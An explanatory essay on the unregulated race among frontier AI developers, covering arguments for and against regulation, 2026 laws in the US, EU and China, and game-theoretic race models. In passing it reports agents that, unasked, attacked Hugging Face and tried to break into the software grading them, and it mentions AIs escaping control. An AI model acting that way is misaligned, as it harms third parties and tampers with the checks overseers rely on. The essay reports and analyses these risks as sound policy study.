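# The unregulated race toward advanced AI: misalignment, concentrated power, surveillance, and the case for speed

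## What is meant by an unregulated race toward advanced AI?

An unregulated race toward advanced AI is one in which several companies, and the states backing them, each try to build the most capable AI systems first, with few binding rules on how fast or how carefully they proceed. The companies compete for customers, investors and researchers, while the states, chiefly the United States and China, compete for military, scientific and economic advantage. Critics think the race makes catastrophe more likely and gives too few people too much power. Its defenders think that speed brings large benefits and that rules would do more harm than the race does.

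The main developers on the American side are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's SpaceX, and DeepSeek is the best known of several in China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, noted in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that AI models now write most of the code at the major AI companies. Four years earlier, they could barely write a coherent line. In late November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased versions of its model Claude had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

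"Unregulated" here means that almost no binding rules limit how capable a system a company may train or dictate how much safety work it must do first. The word exaggerates a little, because AI companies are subject to the same fraud, contract and copyright laws as other companies, and to a few rules aimed at AI.

### The basic terms

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A firm that builds a customer-service assistant on Anthropic's model is not a frontier developer, however good the assistant, because Anthropic trained the model.

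AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. For example, a single system could prepare a company's tax return and design a bridge, both to a professional standard. Some definitions are stricter. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, defines AGI as a hypothetical system with human-level performance on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". The difference matters less to the race than it might seem, because companies and governments act on what they expect a rival to achieve.

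Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals that its developers or users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also counts conflict with human values as misalignment. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had asked them to. They also tried to break into the software that graded their performance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but worries about a more capable swarm with the same tendencies. Misuse differs from misalignment in that the system does what its user wants, as when an AI writes a computer virus at a criminal's request.

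A race is a rivalry in which arriving first is worth so much that each party goes faster than it would if the others slowed down. Two inventors seeking the same patent are in a race, because the first to secure it can leave the other with nothing to show for years of work. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *ai race* adds that each team can gain speed by relaxing its precautions, which is what makes some races dangerous.

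An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who takes it. The textbook case is a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. The owner saves money by not installing a filter, and the neighbours have to wash their clothes again.

Recursive self-improvement happens when AI systems speed up the research that produces more capable AI systems. For example, a model might write better training software, which the company uses to train its next model, which then writes even better software. Amodei thinks this kind of loop is the main reason AI progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026.

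### Competition, racing and missing rules

The phrase "unregulated AI race" combines three things that can each exist without the others: competition between several firms, a reward for being first, and the lack of a binding limit.

Restaurants in a town compete, but they are not in a race, because none gains much by opening a month before the rest. They are also regulated, since a health inspector visits them all. The nuclear arms race of the Cold War was a race without a market, between two governments that each feared falling behind. Missing rules can also do harm without a race, as they did with chlorofluorocarbons. Manufacturers sold these gases for refrigerators and fire extinguishers without knowing that they damaged the ozone layer, and no law required anyone to check. Grey and Segerie (2025) classify that episode as an accident in *The AI Risk Spectrum*.

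The drug industry is a more instructive comparison because its companies also compete to move quickly, but under strict rules. Grey and Segerie observe that drug companies face intense pressure to reach the market early, yet seldom race to the bottom on safety by lowering their standards to match their rivals'. A company has to put a drug through extensive testing before a regulator will let it sell, and one that cuts corners risks rejection, lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Because every competitor must meet the same requirements, a company gains no advantage by skipping them. Grey and Segerie also cite OxyContin, a painkiller that was still marketed aggressively after clinical trials had revealed the risk of addiction. Still, the industry is decent evidence that a common rule can make a race much less dangerous without ending it.

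The remedy depends on which of the three is at fault. If the only problem were the number of firms, merging them into one unregulated monopoly would solve it, but few people on either side would want that. If the problem is a race between states, one country's law is not enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is hard beyond the borders of a sovereign state. The US government can bind Anthropic and OpenAI, but no authority stands above the US and China, so only an agreement between them could bind both.

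### The argument against the race

Critics differ in emphasis, but most versions of their case fit four steps.

1. Each developer gains from speed. Whoever reaches a new capability first gets market share, the best staff and data, and a chance to set the industry's standards.
2. Much of the possible harm would fall on other people.
3. No binding rule makes developers carry that cost, or holds all of them to the same standard.
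4. So developers go faster and take less care than the people exposed to the risk would choose, and the danger grows along three lines: misaligned AI, concentrated power, and cheap surveillance and manipulation.

On the second step, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that developers currently bear only some of the potential harm from AI's risks. A disaster that killed everyone would kill the developers too, so they have a stake in avoiding it, though a far smaller one than the world's. That may be part of why several of them have asked for rules. On the third step, Grey and Segerie contrasted AI with drugs in September 2025. They found that approval processes were minimal or nonexistent for most uses of AI and that liability law was underdeveloped.

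Of the three dangers, misalignment follows most clearly from the premises, because a developer in a hurry has less time for research and testing. Winning the race could give a company more power than anyone should have, even if it took every precaution. Surveillance and manipulation require only a working system and a buyer who wants to use it for those purposes.

Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of a longer case against building AGI soon, lists misalignment, concentrated power, and surveillance among the likely results of a private race with little outside oversight. It also concedes that for several of the risks it lists, it is hard to see what regulation would help. For example, a safety standard for models would not stop a government from using a safe model to watch its citizens. Preventing that would require a rule on how models are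 used, and the government that would have to write the rule may be the one conducting the surveillance.

The conclusion is also comparative. It is that risk is higher without a good common rule than with one, so someone can accept it and still think disaster is unlikely either way.

### The argument for leaving development free

The opposing case deserves the same treatment, and it has more moving parts.

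1. Advanced AI would bring very large benefits, so delay costs lives and prosperity.
2. Most of those benefits, too, would go to people other than the developer. A company that helps to cure a disease collects a small part of what the cure is worth, so the market may move too slowly rather than too fast.
3. Lawmakers do not yet know which harms are real or which safeguards work. Rules written now will probably miss the real dangers, and rules are hard to repeal.
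4. Compliance costs weigh least on the largest companies, and licensing strengthens governments. Regulation would therefore concentrate power, which is one of the things its supporters fear.
5. Restraint binds only those who accept it. Rivals elsewhere, some of them authoritarian states, would carry on.
6. So general law, with new rules for harms as they appear, does better than binding limits on speed.

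The second step is that externalities, the concept the critics rely on, can also be benefits, and nothing in the theory guarantees that the harmful ones are larger.

Amodei illustrates the first step from personal experience. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He sells the product he is forecasting about, though the hope is not unusual. He also accepts much of the fifth step. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then develop advanced AI first. Yet he draws the opposite conclusion about law and wants Congress to slow the pace, so a person can accept the benefits of AI and fear China while still supporting regulation.

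David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, argued for the fourth step in his reply to Amodei's plan. VandeHei and Allen quote him calling it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks argued that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which a big laboratory with one family of models can afford but the many businesses building small custom models cannot. Safety advocates answer that small models carry risks of their own, especially models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards. That answer does not address his point about cost. A rule that applied only above a high threshold of capability would address it better, but would not cover the small models.

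The two arguments conflict at the third step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the problem the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early risk imposing ineffective or unnecessary rules, while those who wait risk serious harm without safeguards. Grey and Segerie describe an older version, the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can still steer it but do not know its effects; by the time they do, it is so embedded in society that changing course is slow and expensive. The defenders are right that law can follow the harms if these are small and visible at first, as most industrial harms have been. But waiting for evidence is a bad plan if the first large failure cannot be undone. The Hugging Face attack supports either view, because it was small and visible but a failure of the same kind could be large next time.

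### How the idea developed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, formalised the worry by modelling teams that can each get ahead by skimping on safety. The paper notes that the model would suit any technology that gives a large advantage to whoever develops it first. At the time, the model did not describe any particular teams. By 2020, 72 projects in 37 countries were working on AGI, according to a survey cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Several belonged to groups that dismissed safety concerns, though most of the 72 were never serious contenders.

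In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) list an "AI race" as one of four sources of catastrophe, alongside malicious use, accidents inside organizations and "rogue" AIs that escape control. They treat the race as a structural cause, because competitive pressure pushes everyone toward unsafe choices that are in nobody's interest. They describe both a military race and a corporate one. They acknowledge that competition between companies can give consumers better products, but still judge a failure to stop AI races "the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe".

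Hendrycks and colleagues drew their evidence largely from other industries. Boeing, for example, rushed an updated aircraft to market to compete with Airbus, and two crashes killed 346 people. But aircraft makers already had to meet strict certification rules, so the case is better evidence of the dangers of racing than of the dangers of missing rules, and it suggests that rules alone may not be enough. They also imagined 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed, and suggested that decades of progress might then fit into a few months. This was a thought experiment in 2023, but Amodei's essays describe a slower version of it as already happening.

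In *The Narrow Path*, a popular TED talk from April 2025, the technologist Tristan Harris described two ways society might distribute AI's power. "Let It Rip" means open models, little regulation, and AI in every business, laboratory and teenager's bedroom. In his account, this would spread the benefits widely but would probably lead to chaos, with floods of deepfakes and fraud, easier hacking, and dangerous biology in the wrong hands. "Lock It Down" means heavy regulation and a few trusted operators. It is meant to provide safety but would probably lead to dystopia, with surveillance everywhere and wealth and power held by a few companies or a state. Harris wanted a narrow path between the two, where power comes with matching responsibility.

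The chart is useful because it shows that rules can go wrong too, but it fits the race of 2026 less well. A handful of companies hold the strongest models, as under "Lock It Down", while few binding rules constrain them, as under "Let It Rip", so the dangers of both axes can occur together. The chart also leaves out misalignment. Harris acknowledged this, noting that it assumes AI's power can be controlled, which he doubted.

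On 12 September 2026, the four biggest laboratories themselves endorsed a slower pace of development, all within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a few "unencumbered" companies racing for market share and investors' cash were "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes", but pointed out that Amodei's own company was winning that race and questioned whether the industry should police itself. On 30 November, Amodei asked for binding law, and OpenAI's founders called for shared limits on how capable AI may become. Two days later, VandeHei and Allen noted that no new laws had been passed in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first appeal.

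## What rules bind frontier developers at the end of 2026?

No law in the United States, the European Union or China limits how quickly a company may make its models more capable. Most existing rules require developers to write down how they manage risk, publish part of that document and report serious accidents.

| Where | What a frontier developer must do | Who enforces it | Main penalty | Can it stop a release? |
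|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Nothing specific to frontier models | Nobody | None | No |
| California: SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report serious incidents | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| New York: RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | State attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No |
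| European Union: AI Act, duties since August 2025 | Document, test and secure the model; reduce serious risks; report incidents | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Not in advance, but the Commission can have a model withdrawn |
| China: Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023 | Pass a security assessment and register before offering a service to the public | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other ministries | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws | Yes, for public services |

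### Europe and China

Since 2 August 2025, anyone releasing a new general-purpose model in the EU has had to prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any risks it finds. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

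The Commission gained the power to fine these developers on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion, enough to change behaviour. But companies do not need approval before a release, and most of the duties apply to models they put on the market, so a company can largely avoid them by keeping a model for its own research. This is a serious gap because the most capable models are often unreleased, like the versions of Claude that found the new attack on encryption.

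China is stricter about releases. Under its Interim Measures, a company that offers the public a service that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The assessment covers ordinary harms such as discrimination, but the measures also require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", and political control is a large part of their purpose. The measures exempt research and internal use, so they don't require a Chinese laboratory to get permission to train a more capable model or to use that model to build the next one.

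### California and New York

California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks they see in their internal use of models.

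The law's main weakness is that each company writes its own framework. The attorney general can sue a company for breaking its published commitments, but a company can choose to commit to little. The $1 million fine is also small, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that these duties cover.

New York came closer to restricting releases. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the condition that it be amended. The amendments removed the prohibition and made the act similar to California's law.

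### Federal orders and the fight over preemption

Congress has passed no law setting safety duties for frontier developers, so federal policy consists mostly of executive orders. These orders instruct government agencies, and a president generally needs authority from Congress to impose duties on private companies. In a 2023 order, President Biden used an existing defence-production law to make developers report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

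On 2 June, Trump issued an order on frontier models, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs the Treasury and two security agencies to develop classified tests of how well models can hack. Developers whose models cross a threshold may then choose to give the government up to 30 days of early access, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the order rules out mandatory licensing or clearance before release. The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

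Another order followed on 29 September, along with an industry accord that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the launch to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The administration has put more effort into removing state rules than into writing federal ones. Preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, has come up repeatedly since 2025. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports another Republican attempt that November, which also failed.

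Trump then acted without Congress. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order of 11 December 2025, uses several kinds of pressure:

- The attorney general must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must identify "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband funding from the states that have them.
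- Two federal regulators must consider whether their existing powers already override some state laws.
- The president's advisers must draft a preemption law for Congress, which may not touch state rules on child safety or on governments' own use of AI.

The order cannot override a state law. Only Congress, a court, or an agency using power that Congress has given it can do that. By June 2026 the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

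The order's main argument is that 50 different sets of rules are hard to comply with, particularly for start-ups. This is a reasonable complaint about a law like Colorado's, which covers many ordinary businesses. It is a much weaker objection to SB 53, whose main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, or to the RAISE Act, which is nearly the same law. The order also states that the country is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win.

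### The deadlock in Congress

The most ambitious attempt at a compromise came on 4 June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. In return, it would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

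By then the leading laboratories were asking to slow down, but the deadlock continued. Trump dismissed the warnings as the work of "negative forces". Sacks told the companies to slow themselves down if they were worried, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, agreed that they did not need Congress for that. Johnson offered to recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution", but warned against rushing into rules that Congress did not understand. Democrats wanted urgent action but disagreed about what it should be. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were working on a narrower plan to make companies test for and report catastrophic risks. In *Washington's AI paralysis*, Basu (2026) judged agreement on federal regulation almost unimaginable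 that year, and probably until early 2029.

Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The advocates have a good point about imminence, since a government may be unable to prove that a disaster is close until it is too late to prevent it. Still, the bill would have let the government block models, which no US statute on AI now does.

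In the House, Trahan has continued with the FRONTIER Act. In July, *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) described it as potentially the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections gives such bills a better chance of a hearing and makes broad preemption harder to pass. The president can still veto legislation, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced.

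### What general law can do

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under general law over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and endangered the public by developing models without adequate safeguards. He alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

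The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. Counting every customer whom the company misled could make the total very large. The state's request for a court order to change how OpenAI works matters more, because a judge could impose safeguards that no AI statute requires. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If he is right, that is a reason for a common rule, since an order against OpenAI would not bind its rivals.

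Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI shows how many older laws might apply. Its claims include negligence and strict liability, under which a company can owe damages even if it was careful, and it seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The state also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

Liability works best when a harm is limited and a court can trace it to one company. The prospect of paying damages gives the company a reason to take care, and no regulator has to decide in advance which precautions are best. Liability works badly for the largest harms because a company cannot pay out more than it has, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the company's assets are worth $100 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected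 loss is only $1 billion, so liability gives it no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. In general, a company with assets *A* has an expected loss of *p* × min(*H*, *A*) from a harm of size *H* and probability *p*.

US law deals with a similar problem in nuclear power by making plant operators carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require neither. Even insurance would not cover everything. Nobody could collect after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts, and a company that gains too much power without breaking a contract or injuring anyone may owe no damages.

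### How far "laissez-faire" fits

The label "unregulated" fits the speed of development in all three jurisdictions, because a company may train the most capable model it can afford. On safety, the label fits US federal law well but California law only partly, since developers there must disclose their precautions and follow them. It is wrong about Europe, where developers of the largest models must test them and reduce their risks, and about AI services offered to the public in China. American companies are also answerable in court, but courts mostly act after the harm, and their remedies are weakest for the disasters that critics of the race fear most.

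## Why would competitors take more risk than any of them wants?

Each AI company may prefer that all of them take more care, but still gain by taking a little less care than the others. Researchers have built mathematical models of this situation since 2013. In all of these models, a race can lead competitors to take more risk than they would jointly choose. The models differ on how much more, and on whether an extra competitor makes things worse.

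### Two teams, one close behind

Armstrong and colleagues imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams' precautions don't affect the outcome because those teams never finish.

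A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival builds a successful one, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, called enmity, is how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows the other's capability. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without being overtaken. To overtake it, the follower must set its own safety below *s* − gap, where *s* is the leader's safety and the gap is the difference in capability. The follower would then succeed with a probability of almost *s* − gap, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*) × *s*. So the follower stays behind only if

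*s* − gap ≤ (1 − *e*) × *s*,

which simplifies to *s* ≤ gap/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *s* = gap/*e*, or complete safety if the gap is at least as large as *e*.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the probability of disaster is 60%. The follower could win only with a safety level below 0.2, which would give it a payoff of less than 0.2, while losing gives it 0.2 (half of 0.4). If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.5, the follower could have won with a payoff of almost 0.3, which is better than the 0.25 it would get by losing.

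Neither team wants this outcome, in which the leader expects a payoff of 0.4 and the follower 0.2. If both took full precautions, the leader would still win, nothing would go wrong, and their payoffs would be 1 and 0.5. But the follower could then cut its safety to just under 0.8, overtake, and raise its payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.8. The leader knows the follower is close enough to do this, so it cuts its own safety first, and that choice creates the danger.

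### More teams, more enmity, more information

In the full model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill mostly decides who wins, and when it is low, a team can gain a lot by cutting corners. The paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
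|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6 | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 6 | 0% | 0.5% | 19% |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 0% | 4% | 16% |

Greater enmity between teams never makes the race safer, but adding teams sometimes does. Extra teams raise the risk when cutting corners greatly improves a team's chance of winning. But when skill matters much more and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

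Complete ignorance of everyone's capabilities, including one's own, is never more dangerous than the alternatives, because a team that does not know whether it is ahead has no reason to take extra risk to win a close race. But once teams know their own capabilities, learning about their rivals' can reduce the danger, as it does in the table's first two rows. The claim in the paper's abstract that more knowledge of either kind means more danger is therefore too simple. AI companies cannot be completely ignorant anyway, because they know roughly how good their own models are and can test whatever their rivals release.

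Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. They also note that secrecy, which sometimes lowers risk in their model, makes trust harder to build. The percentages mean little outside the model because nobody can measure µ or the enmity between OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What a common rule would change

A newer model uses real units, such as months and shares of computing power, though most of its inputs are still assumptions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories during a "takeoff period" that begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.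 A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out all three.

Hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Slower development gives safety research more time to reduce the hazard, but it also means more months of exposure to dangerous systems. Gan defines the value of a month, *V*, as the net reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay. Whether a laboratory accepts the delay depends on its own gains and losses.

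- **Waiting.** Money that arrives a month later is worth slightly less. The monthly discount rate *r* is 0.25%, or 3% a year.
- **The contest.** Whoever leads at the end is likelier to win a commercial prize. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by *e*^κ (here *e* is the mathematical constant, not enmity). With κ = 0.075, that is about 8%. If π is the prize's share of everything at stake for the industry, a month's delay costs one of *N* level laboratories κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* of its expected payoff. With three laboratories and π = 0.5, this comes to 2.5%.
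- **Safety.** Each laboratory causes one *N*th of the total hazard, so its delay alone reduces the hazard by only *V*/*N*. The reduction protects its rivals equally, but it does not count their benefit.

So a racing laboratory accepts a month's delay only if

*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*.

Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the racing hurdle, *V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π. With Gan's numbers, *Nr* is 0.75% a month, of which 0.25% is for waiting and 0.50% is for the benefit to rivals, which the laboratory ignores. The contest adds 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3% a month.

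A common rule that slows every laboratory equally leaves each company's odds of winning unchanged, and each month of delay yields the whole of *V*. The only remaining drawback is the wait itself, so the hurdle falls to *r*, or 0.25% a month. With the same greed and fear of death, the three companies would accept a delay that does one thirty-third as much good as they would require without the rule.

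| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three laboratories, but speed does not help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
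| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Under the common rule, the research share falls to what looks like an absurdly low level, partly because cutting research delays the end of takeoff less than one might expect. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so halving the research share from 50% to 25% adds only about four months. The version with a one-year limit is closer to what a government might try, and it achieves 28 of the 69 percentage points.

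If one laboratory adopts the common-rule pace alone, its two rivals slow from 50% research to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule achieves. A voluntary pledge by all three would not last, because each would gain by speeding up again from the agreed pace.

Gan also finds that complete openness would slow the laboratories to the same pace as the common rule. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and the contest would disappear. Each discovery would speed up everyone, so a laboratory deciding whether to do more research would weigh the full danger against the full gain. This is surprising because publishing research normally seems to speed up a field. The result depends on laboratories publishing everything without delay. If they published late, the discoverer would regain a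 head start, and if they kept some research private, part of the contest would return. Foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out, could also read the findings. I would not treat the result as an argument for releasing today's models openly.

### Where Gan's numbers come from

The 75% and the 18 months are inputs that Gan took, along with the number of companies, from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 blog post by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe.

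Gan also infers the strength of the contest rather than measuring it, by assuming that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research and calculating how much the contest would have to reward speed to make them do so. The model therefore cannot show that commercial rivalry makes companies go this fast, only how strong the rivalry would have to be if they did. The required strength is believable. A laboratory a full year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other would win the prize 55% of the time, compared with 33% if it had no lead.

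The common-rule results depend heavily on how quickly safety research reduces risk, and not at all on the contest. Gan sets that rate using another of the group's illustrative figures, a 40% risk of catastrophe under strict regulation. If safety researchers learned nothing from the extra time, delay would only prolong the exposure, and even a common rule would not slow development. Gan also assumes that safety researchers learn as much from a month at the start of takeoff as from a month at the end. The AI Futures Project thinks that time late in takeoff is worth much more, because more capable AIs could help with the research. If so, much of a 69-month slowdown would come too early, when AIs could help less.

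The gap narrows but does not close when the starting risk is lower. If racing carries a 25% probability of catastrophe, a common rule lowers it to 4%, and the racing hurdle is about 7 times the common-rule hurdle, compared with 33 times in the 75% case. The contest also accounts for less of the gap, 44% compared with 65%, averaged over the order in which Gan removes the two causes. The rest comes from the benefit to rivals that each laboratory ignores. If the risk from racing is below about 12%, impatience and that ignored benefit are enough to push laboratories past the assumed speed even without the contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10%, which is below that threshold.

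The common rule is not the best policy for society either, because it maximises the laboratories' joint payoff, which leaves out what customers would gain from better AI and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases soon could accept the whole derivation and still want a faster pace than 69 months.

### Would fewer competitors help?

In Gan's main results, each added laboratory makes the race worse until research reaches its ceiling. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the risk of "doom" rises.

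They also find a critical market size, below which a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI and above which firms keep racing even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. They keep racing because a firm that drops out gives up its chance of winning without escaping a catastrophe caused by the others. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, suggests that this could explain why some AI executives warn of disaster and ask for regulation while investing billions. A rule that binds everyone relieves them of the pressure to sacrifice safety, so they can want one out of self-interest. The model offers no way to distinguish this motive from the regulatory capture that Sacks alleges.

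More computing power can make the race safer when the number of firms is below the critical size, because each firm can do more safety work alongside its capability research. Above that size, it adds to the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore make the race more dangerous in a concentrated industry, which is what the frontier now looks like.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three authors, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. It finds that two is the worst case and that adding more reduces recklessness. In its model, each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the product stronger, but past some unknown threshold the technology destroys everyone, so the risk depends only on the loosest developer.

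In Polborn's worked example, each developer would lose ten times as much from a catastrophe as it would gain from winning. If a small advantage is very likely to decide the winner, two developers accept a 42% chance of catastrophe, and five accept 32%. If small advantages matter less, the figures are about 7% and 4.5%. Five developers accept less risk than two because a small gain in strength is less likely to beat everybody, while each developer's loss from dying is the same however many others die too.

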